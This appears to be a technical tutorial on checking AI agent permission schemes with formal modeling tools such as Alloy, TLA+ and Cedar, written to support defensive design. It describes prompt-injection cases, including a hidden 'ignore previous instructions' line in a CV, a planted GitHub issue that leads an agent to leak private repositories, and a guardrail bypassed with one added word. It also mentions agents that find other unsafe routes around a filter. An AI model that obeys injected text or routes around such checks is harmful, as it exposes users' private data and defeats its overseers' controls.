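# Lightweight formal modeling of permission and tool-access policies for AI agents

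## What a permission scheme for an AI agent contains

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses each step of a task and ordinary programs carry it out. Most steps are calls to tools, which are functions outside the model that read files, fetch web pages, send email or run code. A wrong call can delete a record or email a confidential document to a stranger, so developers restrict the agent with a permission scheme. The scheme includes everything that determines which tool calls go through: the written rules, any labels on data, requests for human approval, the agent's credentials, and the code that enforces all of it.

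Lightweight formal modeling is a way to check such a scheme before the agent is put into use. An engineer writes a formal model, which is a short mathematical description of the design, and a property the design should have, such as "no confidential file reaches an outsider". A program then searches for a case that breaks the property. Alloy and TLA+, two languages for this work, come from ordinary software design. The search can find a mistake in the design with little effort, but it does not prove the finished product safe. According to NIST, the US standards agency, rules need checking because enforcing a policy correctly only helps if the policy is right, and written rules do not always match what their authors wanted.

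### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. Its context is the text that holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and any tool results so far. On each turn, the language model reads the context and either answers the user or proposes a tool call. The proposal is structured text naming a tool and its arguments (for an email, an address, a subject and a body), and the model cannot run the tool itself. A separate program, the enforcement point, intercepts the proposal and applies the policy, the written rules that map a requested call to allow, deny or ask. If the answer is allow, the tool runs, its result is added to the context, and the next turn begins.

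That last step, in which a tool's result joins the context, causes much of the trouble described below. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result can influence all later reasoning, including which tool the language model picks next and what arguments it passes.

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first match decides, so a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. Instructions in the prompt influence what the language model attempts, but they do not change what the program permits. Developers can also add hooks, which are small programs that run before the rules are checked. A hook can refuse a call outright, but if it approves one, the deny and ask rules still apply. Although this logic is small, a developer can get the order of precedence wrong.

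### Tools, servers, approvals and credentials

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and that a Linux Foundation body now governs. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The application that runs the agent contains a client, which fetches the list of tools from the server and later sends calls to it. Each entry in the list has a name, a plain-language description and a schema for the arguments. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, report more than 10,000 active servers and 177,000 tools in early 2026. They also cite a survey in which the share of tools that change something in the outside world rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

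Servers can attach hints to a tool, including four yes-or-no claims about its behavior: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it interacts with an open world of outside parties. Omitted hints default to the riskiest value. A client might skip the confirmation dialog for a tool marked read-only, but nothing verifies the hint, so a dishonest server can apply it to a tool that deletes files. The project behind the protocol, Model Context Protocol (2026), therefore advises developers to treat hints from untrusted servers as information only and to rely on sandboxes and network controls for guarantees.

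An approval is a pause in which a person accepts or refuses a proposed call. The current Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that the application show the arguments before sending them. A compliant client may ignore both recommendations, since they are worded as "should". Doshi and colleagues note that people who see too many approval prompts get used to them and stop reading them.

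A delegated credential is a login or token that lets the agent act on somebody's behalf. In the simplest arrangement, the agent works through the user's own account and can access whatever the user can. Narrower tokens allow less access, but their expiry and revocation add complications.

According to lecture slides from UT Austin, every permission system determines two things: what the agent can access and when it must ask for approval. Restricting access requires limits that hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing, such as a sandbox that the operating system enforces.

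### An office assistant

The running example is a fictional office assistant that works for one employee through that employee's account. It has six tools and an initial policy.

| Tool | What it does | First policy |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Returns recent messages from the employee's mailbox, whoever sent them | Allow |
| `search_files` | Returns passages from company files that the employee can open | Allow |
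| `fetch_url` | Requests a web address and returns the text of the page | Allow |
| `send_email` | Sends a message from the employee's address | Allow to colleagues; ask for outsiders |
| `save_note` | Stores text in the assistant's own notebook | Allow |
| `read_note` | Returns a stored note | Allow |

The enforcement point denies any other call. The reasons for the rules are easy to infer. Email to an outsider is the obvious way for material to leave the company, so a person reviews it before it is sent. The notebook stays inside the company. `fetch_url` looks read-only because it retrieves a page and changes nothing at the company, and asking for approval of every page would make the assistant tedious to use for research.

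Many teams would ship this scheme, but it permits a leak that is hard to see by checking the rules one at a time. Six tools give 1,296 different sequences of four calls, even before counting the possible arguments.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

`read_inbox` returns text that strangers wrote, and the language model reads it in the same context as the employee's request. This exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which the model takes text in the data it reads as instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the system may well do so.

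The title refers to an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers prevent it by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no such separation, because they only predict the next token from the text so far. Training a model to prioritize its operator's instructions and marking which passages are data both make an attack less likely to succeed, but an attacker can rephrase and try again, and may need to succeed only once.

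The practical advice is therefore to plan for the worst case, as if the attacker could call the agent's tools directly. This suits formal modeling well because the modeler doesn't have to describe how a language model reasons. The modeler can let the language model propose any call at any time and check whether the rest of the permission scheme still holds.

Security engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the administrators gave the compiler permission to write to that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the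 operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler is the deputy, a program that someone without its authority induces to use that authority for them. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the license, and could not specify which one it was using when it opened a file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody granted the license for an unrelated purpose. Finding the problem in advance would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, which an automatic search is good at.

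Hardy's colleagues first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but they soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user who wants output in a certain file gives the compiler a capability for that file, and can give only capabilities the user already has. MCP servers use handles to keep track of things such as a shopping cart between calls. According to the guidance in the MCP specification, a handle is "a name, not a capability", so a server that authenticates its callers should check their authorization on every call.

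David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could repair its compiler, but nobody can yet repair a language model the same way, so protection has to come from deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do after someone confuses it.

### Permitted calls that leak

A permission scheme can use access control, information flow control, or both. Access control decides whether a single call may happen, based on who is asking, for which tool, and with which arguments. Information flow control restricts where data may go after it has been accessed, usually with labels that mark how confidential or trustworthy the data is. Whatever the agent derives from labeled data inherits the label, and the system blocks steps that would carry confidential data to a public place. The office assistant's rule for `send_email` is pure access control. It checks only the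 recipient's address, so a message to a colleague goes through even if it contains a salary file that the colleague should not see.

Doshi and colleagues illustrate the gap with a calendar agent and no attacker. A user books an appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, the appointment clashes with a work meeting, and the user agrees to move the meeting. The agent moves it and discloses the appointment in the email that notifies colleagues. It had permission to read the calendar, change the meeting and send the email. The two kinds of control are both relevant to confused deputy attacks, however. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gave the first formal definition, within a programming language, of what it means for a program to be free of such attacks. They related it to information flow integrity,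 which is roughly the requirement that untrustworthy data not influence trusted actions.

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by Invariant Labs, shows what can happen when there is an attacker. Invariant Labs is a security company that sells defenses against this kind of attack, and it staged this one on demo repositories, so no real user lost data. The target was GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent work with code repositories. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the server works on the user's account, so the agent could see both private and public repositories.

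The researchers set up a user with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository. Playing the attacker, the researchers filed one that contained instructions for an agent. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The agent read the malicious issue, pulled data from the private repositories into its context, and published it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. Anyone could then read about the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

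Invariant Labs stresses that the server had no bug and that every tool was trustworthy. A user might want an agent to read issues, read a private repository or open a pull request. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, so the attack works only if the user has waived the prompts or clicks through them. Invariant Labs reports that "many users" choose "Always Allow", but gives no figure.

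Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the general pattern, in which an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. The GitHub server alone provided all three capabilities. More often they come from several servers that a user has combined in one session, and Model Context Protocol concludes that risk belongs to the session as a whole. For example, whether an email search tool is safe depends on what else the agent can call.

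Invariant Labs proposes a rule that checks pairs of calls. If an agent has already acted on one repository, the rule blocks any action on another in the same session. This would have stopped the demonstration, but it would also stop an agent from comparing two of the user's own projects. Because the rule applies only to repository actions, it would not stop private code from leaving through an email tool.

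GitHub (2025) added protections to the server that December. By default, the server strips invisible characters and hidden markup from issues and pull requests before the language model reads them. An optional lockdown mode withholds content in public repositories written by anyone without permission to change the code. Neither measure covers every GitHub product. Levi reported in *GitLost* in July 2026 that researchers at the security company Noma had repeated the pattern against GitHub Agentic Workflows, a separate service in which an agent responds to events in a repository. The workflow could read issues, read other repositories in the organization and post public comments. The researchers wrote an issue in plain English that posed as a request from a sales executive and contained no hidden text for a filter to strip. GitHub had guardrails against this scenario, but adding the word "Additionally"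 to the request bypassed them. The agent posted the contents of a file from a private repository as a public comment.

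## How Alloy and TLA+ search a design for flaws

The GitHub attacks chained steps that the permission scheme allowed one at a time. A program can look for such chains in a description of the design, without a language model or an attacker, if the description is precise enough to search and easy enough to write that somebody will write it.

In *Lightweight formal methods*, Jackson and Wing argued for descriptions of this kind because conventional formal methods cost too much. By their account, a proof usually costs about ten times as much as its specification, and the specification alone often exceeds a project's budget. In their alternative, the engineer describes only the part of the system whose risk justifies the expense, in a language restricted enough for a program to analyze, and doesn't write a proof.

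Critics objected that searching only a finite set of cases reduces analysis to testing, because finding no error does not show that there are none. Jackson and Wing answered that the problem with testing is instead that it misses bugs because it samples a tiny share of the cases. A program that checks every case in an enormous but finite set finds bugs much more reliably.

A partial description of the office assistant can keep just the tools, the addresses and the rules, and leave out the wording of emails, the contents of the web and how a language model works.

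### Alloy and the search for a bad structure

Alloy, which Jackson later developed, describes a design as sets of objects and relations between them. The `send_email` rule, for example, allows mail to colleagues but requires approval for mail to outsiders. A company address can be a mailing list, and a list can contain other lists. Suppose the enforcement point therefore looks up the members of a list and requests approval if any of them is an outsider. The developers want to know whether unapproved mail can still reach an outsider.

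```
abstract sig Address {}
sig Outside extends Address {}
sig Company extends Address {}
sig List extends Company { members: set Address }

fact { no l: List | l in l.^members }

pred allowed [a: Address] {
  a in Company and no (a.members & Outside)
}

assert NoOutsider {
  all a: Address | allowed[a] implies no (a.*members & Outside)
}
check NoOutsider for 4
```

Each `sig`, or signature, declares a set of objects. Here every address is either outside or inside the company, and some company addresses are lists. The relation `members` is a set of pairs, each linking a list to an address on it. A `fact` is a constraint that holds in every case Alloy checks, in this case that the mail server refuses any list that contains itself. The symbol `^` follows a relation one or more times, so `l.^members` includes members of members, and `*` also includes the starting point. The predicate `allowed`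 is the enforcement point's rule. The `assert` is the claim that should follow from everything above it, and the last line tells Alloy to look for a counterexample with at most four addresses, a limit called the scope.

The description does not specify how many lists exist or who is on them. An empty Alloy description permits everything, and each constraint removes possibilities, whereas an ordinary program does only what someone has written code for. The search therefore covers every arrangement of up to four addresses that the fact does not exclude. Searching for any structure of limited size that satisfies a set of logical constraints is called model finding.

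Alloy finds a counterexample in which list A contains list B, and list B contains an outsider. The enforcement point checks only A's direct member, B, which is a company address, so it allows the message. Writing `a.^members` in the rule fixes this by making the enforcement point expand nested lists too, and the check then finds no counterexample. The counterexample needs three addresses, so a search with a scope of two would have passed the faulty rule. A later section covers the evidence on whether real flaws tend to fit inside small scopes.

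Trying every arrangement one by one works only for very small designs. A relation on n objects has n × n possible pairs, and each pair is either present or absent, which gives 2^(n×n) possible values. That is 65,536 values for four objects and 33,554,432 for five. A design with five such relations over five objects has about 4 × 10^37 combinations, and a computer checking a billion per second would need roughly a hundred billion times the age of the universe to try them all.

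Alloy avoids the enumeration by translating the question into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether some setting of yes-or-no variables makes a formula true. A library called Kodkod does the translation by creating one variable for each possible pair ("address 2 is on list 1") and turning the facts into formulas over those variables. *PORTUS* (Dancy, Day and colleagues, 2025) explains that Kodkod writes out an operator like `^` in full for the given scope, which is possible because the scope limits the length of a chain of lists among four addresses. The formula includes the negated assertion, so any solution is a counterexample, which Alloy converts back into a diagram of lists and members. If no solution exists, the assertion holds for every case within the scope.

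A SAT solver, the program that solves the formula, sets a few variables at a time and drops a partial setting as soon as it contradicts the formula. Suppose the solver is looking for a bad message to list 1 and has put an outsider directly on that list. The rule already blocks the message however the other 15 pairs are set, so the solver discards all 32,768 arrangements of them at once. Kodkod also adds constraints to avoid repeating cases that differ only in how the objects are numbered. The search still grows exponentially in the worst case, and Dancy and colleagues note that the method runs into limits as scopes increase.

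Alloy can use the same kind of search to find behavior that a policy should allow. Its `run` command searches for any example that satisfies the constraints, such as a list to which the rule still allows mail. This matters because a rule that denied every message would pass the check above. Doshi and colleagues used both kinds of search on their calendar agent. Their Alloy description contains execution steps, tools, labeled messages and a condition that is true when private data reaches an unauthorized tool. Alloy quickly found leaks when there was no policy. With the policy, it found none within its bounds and could still produce runs in which the agent creates an event, reschedules it and notifies the participants without disclosing private data.

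Older versions of Alloy had no built-in notion of time, so users had to model sequences of steps by hand. Alloy 6 added the keyword `var` for sets and relations that can change, a prime mark for a value in the next state (`members'`), and operators such as `always`, `eventually` and `once`. If the user has defined `sending` and `approved`, `always (sending implies once approved)` requires that whenever sending occurs, approval has occurred in the same state or an earlier one. Alloy 6 returns each result as a trace, an infinite sequence of states stored as a finite sequence that loops back from its end. By default, it searches traces of up to ten steps. A user can remove that limit with a different solver, but the search may then take very long or run out of memory.

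According to Alloy Documentation, a plain `fact` in a description with changing parts constrains only the initial state, which newcomers may miss. If an engineer writes "no list contains an outsider" without `always`, the description excludes outsiders at the start but allows them to join one step later.

### TLA+ and the search for a bad order of events

Leslie Lamport designed TLA+ for systems in which several things happen at once, and Alloy's treatment of time follows his approach, according to Practical Alloy's *Behavioral modeling*. In a TLA+ description, a state gives each variable a value. The formula `Init` describes the starting states, and the formula `Next` describes the permitted steps. In `Next`, an unprimed variable stands for the value before the step and a primed one for the value after it.

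Suppose the company caps the office assistant at one email per task. The language model can propose two calls together, and the enforcement point handles them in parallel. For each call, it first compares a counter with the cap and later sends the email and increases the counter.

```
EXTENDS Naturals
VARIABLES stage, count

Init == /\ stage = [c \in {1, 2} |-> "proposed"]
        /\ count = 0

Check(c) == /\ stage[c] = "proposed" /\ count < 1
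            /\ stage' = [stage EXCEPT ![c] = "allowed"]
            /\ count' = count

Send(c) == /\ stage[c] = "allowed"
           /\ stage' = [stage EXCEPT ![c] = "sent"]
           /\ count' = count + 1

Next == \E c \in {1, 2} : Check(c) \/ Send(c)

OneEmail == ~(stage[1] = "sent" /\ stage[2] = "sent")
```

The symbols `/\`, `\/` and `~` mean "and", "or" and "not", and `\E` means "there is some". `OneEmail` is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach.

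TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, starts from the states that satisfy `Init`, computes every state that one step of `Next` can produce, tests the invariant in each new state, and repeats until it finds no new states. This example has nine reachable states, and `OneEmail` fails in the one that takes the most steps to reach. TLC then prints an error trace, the sequence of steps that leads to that state: check call 1, check call 2, send email 1, send email 2. Both checks happen while the counter is still zero, so a developer who tests the cap by sending one email after another will not see the failure.

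The repair is to increase the counter during the check, so that the first allowed call uses up the cap. The repaired design has five reachable states, and the invariant holds in all of them. (TLC by default also reports any state with no possible next step as a deadlock. A finished task is such a state, so the engineer switches that test off here, as Sergey, in *Specifying Systems in TLA+*, advises for some of his teaching examples.)

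Real designs have far more states, and the number grows quickly. In *Specification and Verification With the TLA+ Trifecta*, Konnov, Kuppe and Merz (2022) described a network whose nodes must detect that all work has finished. With up to three pending messages per node, four nodes gave 4,097 states and six gave 262,145. For a concrete algorithm that does the same job, TLC explored 1.3 million states in 42 seconds with three nodes, and 219 million in about 50 minutes with four. When a full search is impractical, TLC can follow random runs instead. Konnov and colleagues introduced six bugs seen in their classes, one at a time, and random exploration found each one within two or three seconds in most attempts.

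Those figures come from an algorithm chosen to be difficult. Some evidence suggests that the numbers stay manageable for AI agents. In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote coordination protocols for 48 tasks in which several agents share resources and exchange messages. The verified protocols had between 30 and 7.7 million states, and TLC finished checking each one in under a minute. However, the researchers chose the tasks and the limits on message queues themselves, and five of the 29 repairs dealt with a timed-out search by lowering a limit or simplifying the protocol.

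Apalache, a second checker for the same language, converts all runs up to a chosen length into one set of constraints instead of listing states. It passes the constraints to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas over numbers, strings and similar data can be satisfied. On the four-node network, Konnov and colleagues checked runs of up to ten steps in less than a minute, without limiting the number of pending messages. Apalache slows down considerably on longer runs.

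Apalache can also show that a property holds for runs of any length, if somebody supplies an inductive invariant that implies the property. An inductive invariant is a condition that holds in every starting state and still holds after any step from a state that satisfies it. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written TLA+ proofs, checks these three requirements with separate Apalache commands, each covering at most one step.

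The repaired email cap shows why the candidate usually has to be stronger than the property itself. `OneEmail` fails the step check because it holds in a state where call 1 is sent and call 2 is allowed, and one more step from there sends the second email. The repaired system can never reach that state, but the step check starts from every state that satisfies `OneEmail`. A better candidate is "the number of calls that are allowed or sent equals the counter, and the counter is at most one". It excludes that state and passes all three checks. Finding such conditions takes ingenuity, but it can make large systems quick to check. Konnov and colleagues ran the step check for a network of 100 nodes in 20 seconds.

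### Which tool for which flaw

Alloy suits questions about structure, where the danger is an arrangement nobody anticipated, such as nested lists, overlapping groups, or a folder shared from inside another folder. TLC handles these questions badly because it has to start from every possible arrangement, which means 65,536 cases for four objects and 33 million for five. TLC suits questions about order and concurrency, where the arrangement is simple but many events can interleave. Alloy 6 can express those questions too, but its searches usually cover only short traces.

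SMT solvers are better suited to rules about numbers and text. Alloy represents an integer as a short string of bits, which is clumsy for a rule about payments above a certain amount. An SMT solver reasons about the amount directly, without a list of candidate values. The engineer states the rule, negates the desired property and checks whether both can be true at once. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the property holds. Dancy and colleagues combined the two approaches by connecting Alloy to SMT solvers, and compared the result with Kodkod on 63 expert-written Alloy descriptions. The SMT-based version was competitive overall and scaled better on some descriptions, though they expect no single solver to be best for every problem.

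### Leaving the language model unconstrained

The two small examples barely mention the language model. A description of a whole agent can follow the worst-case advice on prompt injection by assuming that the language model may propose any call, with any arguments, at every step, and that the enforcement point allows or refuses it. In TLA+, this adds one alternative to `Next`, which says that there is some tool and some argument such that the policy allows the call, and the call happens. Alloy requires even less work because anything the engineer does not constrain can already vary freely.

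*Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?*, by the security blogger joe-b-security, describes the language model in such a specification as a process that can return any string at every step. A search cannot run through every string, so the engineer sorts arguments into a few kinds. For the office assistant, an address might be a colleague's or an outsider's, and a message might or might not contain text from a confidential file. Xia and colleagues wrote each agent decision as an either/or branch. If a reviewing agent can approve a draft or request changes, TLC explores both, even if the language model would almost always approve.

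Designers of defenses make the same choice when they define what an attacker can do. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for passing security information between an agent's components, assumes that an attacker can make the language model emit arbitrary operations, arguments and destinations. *Trident* (2026) gives proofs of its security guarantees, checked by the proof assistant Lean. These proofs cover only the program between the agent and its tools, and they do not depend on any language model behaving correctly.

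A result about an unconstrained chooser also applies to any real language model. Let R be the set of all runs that the formal model permits when the chooser is unconstrained. The language model's run begins in a state where some run in R begins. Suppose its first k steps match the first k steps of a run in R. Whatever call the language model proposes next, the unconstrained chooser could have proposed it in the same state, and the enforcement point would have treated it the same way, so the first k + 1 steps also match a run in R. By induction, every run of the language model belongs to R. If no run in R reaches a forbidden state, the real agent never reaches one either.

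Randomness in the agent's choices doesn't affect the result, because the free chooser in the formal model could make any of the same choices. The developer also doesn't have to repeat the check after changing the prompt or upgrading to a new language model, as long as the tools and the enforcement code stay the same. Testing lacks this advantage, because results from one language model are weak evidence about the next. This reasoning assumes that the rest of the formal model, including how it sorts tool arguments into kinds, covers everything the deployed system can do.

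Modeling the agent as a free chooser works only for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. It doesn't work for liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. The chooser can call `read_inbox` forever, so a check that the user's request eventually gets an answer will fail, and the failure is not evidence of how a real language model behaves. The check would pass if we assumed that the chooser eventually does the helpful thing, but the result would then depend on behavior that nobody can guarantee.

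In *Modeling Adversaries with TLA+*, Wayne shows the difference between safety and liveness with a controller that keeps a number between 2 and 4. Without interference, the controller brings the number into that range and holds it there. Wayne then added an outside world that can set the number to anything from 0 to 10 at any moment. The liveness property, that the number eventually settles in range, immediately failed, with a trace that alternates between 0 and 1. The safety property, that the controller's own actions never push the number out of range, still held. Xia and colleagues left liveness out for a related reason: a reviewer who rejects a draft indefinitely may be doing the job properly.

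Usefulness therefore needs a separate check. Dongol (2026) notes in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that an enforcement point that denies every call trivially meets his definition of security. A search with `run` can at least show whether a useful run is possible. If even a free chooser cannot finish the task within the scope, no real language model can finish it in a run of that size, and the policy is probably too strict. Finding a useful run is weaker evidence, because a real language model may never take that path. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites one experiment with agents that carry out transactions. A filter stopped 94% of the unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, and in most settings they finished fewer than one task in twenty without either an error or a violation. This is a single study,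 but it is a reason not to treat a passed safety check as a sign that the agent works.

### Are the traces realistic?

An agent modeled as free to choose any action will do things that no sensible language model would do. joe-b-security points out that, in practice, some traces may correspond to no real attack, and it is hard to tell a flaw in the architecture from an artifact of the description. This matters when an engineer has many counterexamples to review and little time.

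The main reply is that an attacker can steer the choice, so a sequence that would never occur by accident becomes likely once somebody writes an email asking for it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents through the data the agents read. Attacks succeeded 8,648 times, and none of the 13 language models resisted them all. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lowest rate is worrying when attempts are free. If each attempt succeeded independently at 0.5%, a hundred emails would have about a 39% chance of at least one success.

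Newer language models resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against its predecessor. This trend weakens the reply somewhat for casual attacks, but it helps little for a company whose agent reads mail from strangers all day. Agents can also leak information without being attacked, as when the calendar agent of Doshi and colleagues disclosed a medical appointment.

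A counterexample trace that needs two tool calls is more worrying than one that needs nine in an exact order, so it makes sense to deal with the short traces first. Sorting traces by cause also helps. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) used TLC to check protocols that connect agents. Their TLA+ descriptions separate protocol steps, non-malicious environment steps (such as a credential expiring), and adversary steps, so each trace shows whether the failure requires an attacker. They also kept a separate category for counterexamples that arise only because the formal model contains an unsupported assumption.

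### Tightening the description

If too many traces look absurd, the engineer can restrict the chooser, but only in ways the deployed system also enforces. The induction above holds only if the free chooser can do everything the real language model can do. Forbidding a call in the formal model because the language model "would never do that" breaks the argument, and an attacker will try to induce exactly that kind of call.

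A fixed plan is the strongest such restriction. In the agents that Dongol studies, a trusted planner turns the user's request into a list of tool calls before the agent reads anything a stranger wrote. A trusted program then carries out the list, and the language model handles only steps that need it, such as summarizing an email. If the program refuses every call outside the plan, the formal model can allow only the next planned call at each step instead of any call. For the office assistant, this reduces the 1,296 possible sequences of four calls to one, and only some of the arguments can still vary.

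Dongol assumes less. In his basic attack, the language model can obey an instruction hidden in something it has read and make one unplanned call in place of the planned step, using anything in the agent's memory. To work out when to withdraw the tools that such a call could use, he compares three agents that each lock the sending tool at a different moment. The first reads an untrusted email, then a secret, and then locks the tool, which leaves time to send the secret. The second locks the tool between reading the email and reading the secret, but it may already hold sensitive data from an earlier session. Only the third, which locks the tool before reading the email, is safe whatever the language model does. Dongol used a proof assistant to prove the general rule for attackers who see the agent's messages but not their timing. However, an agent under this rule cannot reply to the email it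 has just read.

The description can also be tighter if the planner's inputs are restricted. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent whose planner never receives tool outputs or stored data in its context. A formal model of that design can make the choice of tools depend only on the user's request, while still allowing attacker-supplied values in the arguments. Stored data has to be kept out of the planner's context too, because text saved during one request, for example in the office assistant's notebook, could otherwise influence the plan for a later one.

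Xia and colleagues tested agents under enforcement that was looser than the formal description. TLC had verified the full order of steps in each protocol, but at run time code enforced only which locks and message channels an agent could use. The order of steps was left to the prompt. With the stronger of two language models, the agents committed no lock violations, yet 8.8% of runs ended in deadlock. The researchers traced these deadlocks to agents that departed from the verified order.

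### The argument for checking before deployment

Suppose that a team has described its permission scheme, left the language model free wherever no code restrains it, searched up to some scope, and found no counterexample. To conclude that the deployed agent will not do what the team fears, it needs four premises:

1. The language model can be left unconstrained, so that nobody has to predict what it will choose.
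2. Flaws appear in small cases, so that a search of limited size would have found them.
3. The formal model matches the deployed system, including the enforcement code, the tools and the credentials.
4. The properties express what people want, so that a design that satisfies them is one they would accept.

For safety properties, the induction supports leaving the language model unconstrained. The other three premises are claims about software and people that no solver can settle. A counterexample depends on fewer assumptions. It does not require flaws to be small in general, because the search has already found this one, and the team can test it by replaying its steps against the real system.

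## Checking what a set of access rules allows

The written policy is usually the easiest part of a permission scheme to check, because it is already precise enough for a program to read. Checking the policy alone shows what the rules permit in combination, which people often misjudge, but it doesn't cover what the tools do or the order of events.

### A policy as a function

A policy is a function that takes a request and returns a decision. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, write a request as four values: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource, and the context, which can include the time or a tool's arguments. In the Amazon policies they study, a request r goes through only under this condition:

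allowed(r) = (at least one allow rule matches r) and (no deny rule matches r)

Each rule is a logical condition on the four values, so the whole policy is one formula. A solver can search for a request that satisfies this formula and any other conditions the engineer adds. If no request satisfies a rule's condition, the rule never applies and probably contains a mistake. If a request matches both an allow rule and a deny rule, the policy denies it. The engineer may intend this overlap, but if the deny rule covers every request the allow rule covers, the allow rule has no effect.

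The most useful query compares two policies, A and B, by searching for a request that A allows and B does not. Running it in both directions gives four possible results.

| Request allowed by A but not B | Request allowed by B but not A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | A and B are equivalent |
| Exists | None | A is more permissive |
| None | Exists | A is less permissive |
| Exists | Exists | Each allows something the other does not |

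If A is the new version of a policy and B the old one, the query shows what the edit newly allows. If B is a written requirement, such as "anything except unapproved email to outsiders", the query shows whether A violates it.

### A one-character edit

Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, can express the office assistant's email rule. Cedar can only allow or deny a request, so this example assumes that the enforcement point asks a person to approve the call and sets `approved` to true once they accept.

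```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when {
  context.input.to like "*@example.com" || context.approved
};
```

The asterisk matches any text. The company then opens a British office, whose addresses end in `@uk.example.com`, and employees complain that the assistant asks for approval whenever they write to a colleague there. A developer deletes the `@` from the pattern so that it covers both offices. Test messages to both offices go through, and a message to a customer still requires approval.

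The developer now asks a solver for a request that the new rule allows and the old one does not. It might return an unapproved message to `ana@uk.example.com`, which is the purpose of the edit. The developer therefore excludes the intended change and asks again: does any address match `*example.com` but neither `*@example.com` nor `*@uk.example.com`? This time the solver returns something like `ana@notexample.com`. An attacker could register such a domain, and the assistant would send mail there without asking anybody. (The solver may first return strings that are not email addresses at all, until the developer adds a condition to rule them out.)

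Listing the two full patterns separately fixes the problem. The second query then has no solution, so the edit newly allows mail to the British office and nothing else. The second query matters here because the developer already knew that the new rule was more permissive.

### Early work with Alloy and decision diagrams

*Automated Verification of Access Control Policies* (Hughes and Bultan, 2004) translates policies written in XACML, an industry standard, into Alloy. An XACML policy can permit a request, deny it, not apply to it, or fail with an error. Organizations can combine policies under different conventions, such as letting any permit override a deny or letting the first applicable policy decide. The translation reduces any such combination to three sets of requests: those permitted, those denied, and those that cause an error. Alloy then compares two policies by checking whether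 one policy's sets contain the other's.

Hughes and Bultan use an election as their example. One policy lets people vote if they are at least 18 and have not voted yet, and a second lets people look up the current results. They combined the two so that a permit overrides a deny, then checked whether the combined policy still turned away everyone under 18 who tried to vote. Alloy almost immediately found a counterexample in which a 17-year-old who has already voted sends one request both to vote and to see the results. The second policy permits the request because it includes a lookup, and that permit overrides the first policy's denial.

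The flaw exists because an XACML request can contain several actions, but the policy author expected only one. The same mistake is easy to make with tool calls. If `send_email` accepts a list of recipients, a rule that checks whether a colleague is on the list will also allow a message addressed to both a colleague and an outsider.

Hughes and Bultan also timed a longer sample policy from the XACML standard on a 1 GHz computer. Confirming that a subset of the policy was consistent with the whole took 10 seconds with a scope of one and 64 seconds with a scope of four, and Alloy failed at larger scopes. They acknowledged that when a policy involved unbounded data such as numbers, a check that found no counterexample covered only the sizes searched. They also acknowledged that when a policy called a function Alloy could not express, the translation let the function return any value, so a counterexample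 could be a false alarm.

In 2005, researchers at Brown University and Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented Margrave, a tool mainly for comparing two versions of a policy. It stores each version as a decision diagram, a graph that gives the decision for every combination of the policy's yes-or-no conditions. From the two diagrams, it computes every request whose decision has changed, and the user can then query that set. This method, called change-impact analysis, suits teams that have never written down formal requirements, because people can often recognize an unwanted change even if they could not have specified it beforehand.

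A few years later, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had its own policy language, which at first covered only a message queue service. In *On the modelling and analysis of Amazon Web Services access policies*, Power, Slaymaker and Simpson described the language in Z, a notation suited to proof, and then in Alloy. Formal models of XACML had left out its harder parts, but the AWS language was simple enough for the Oxford group to model completely.

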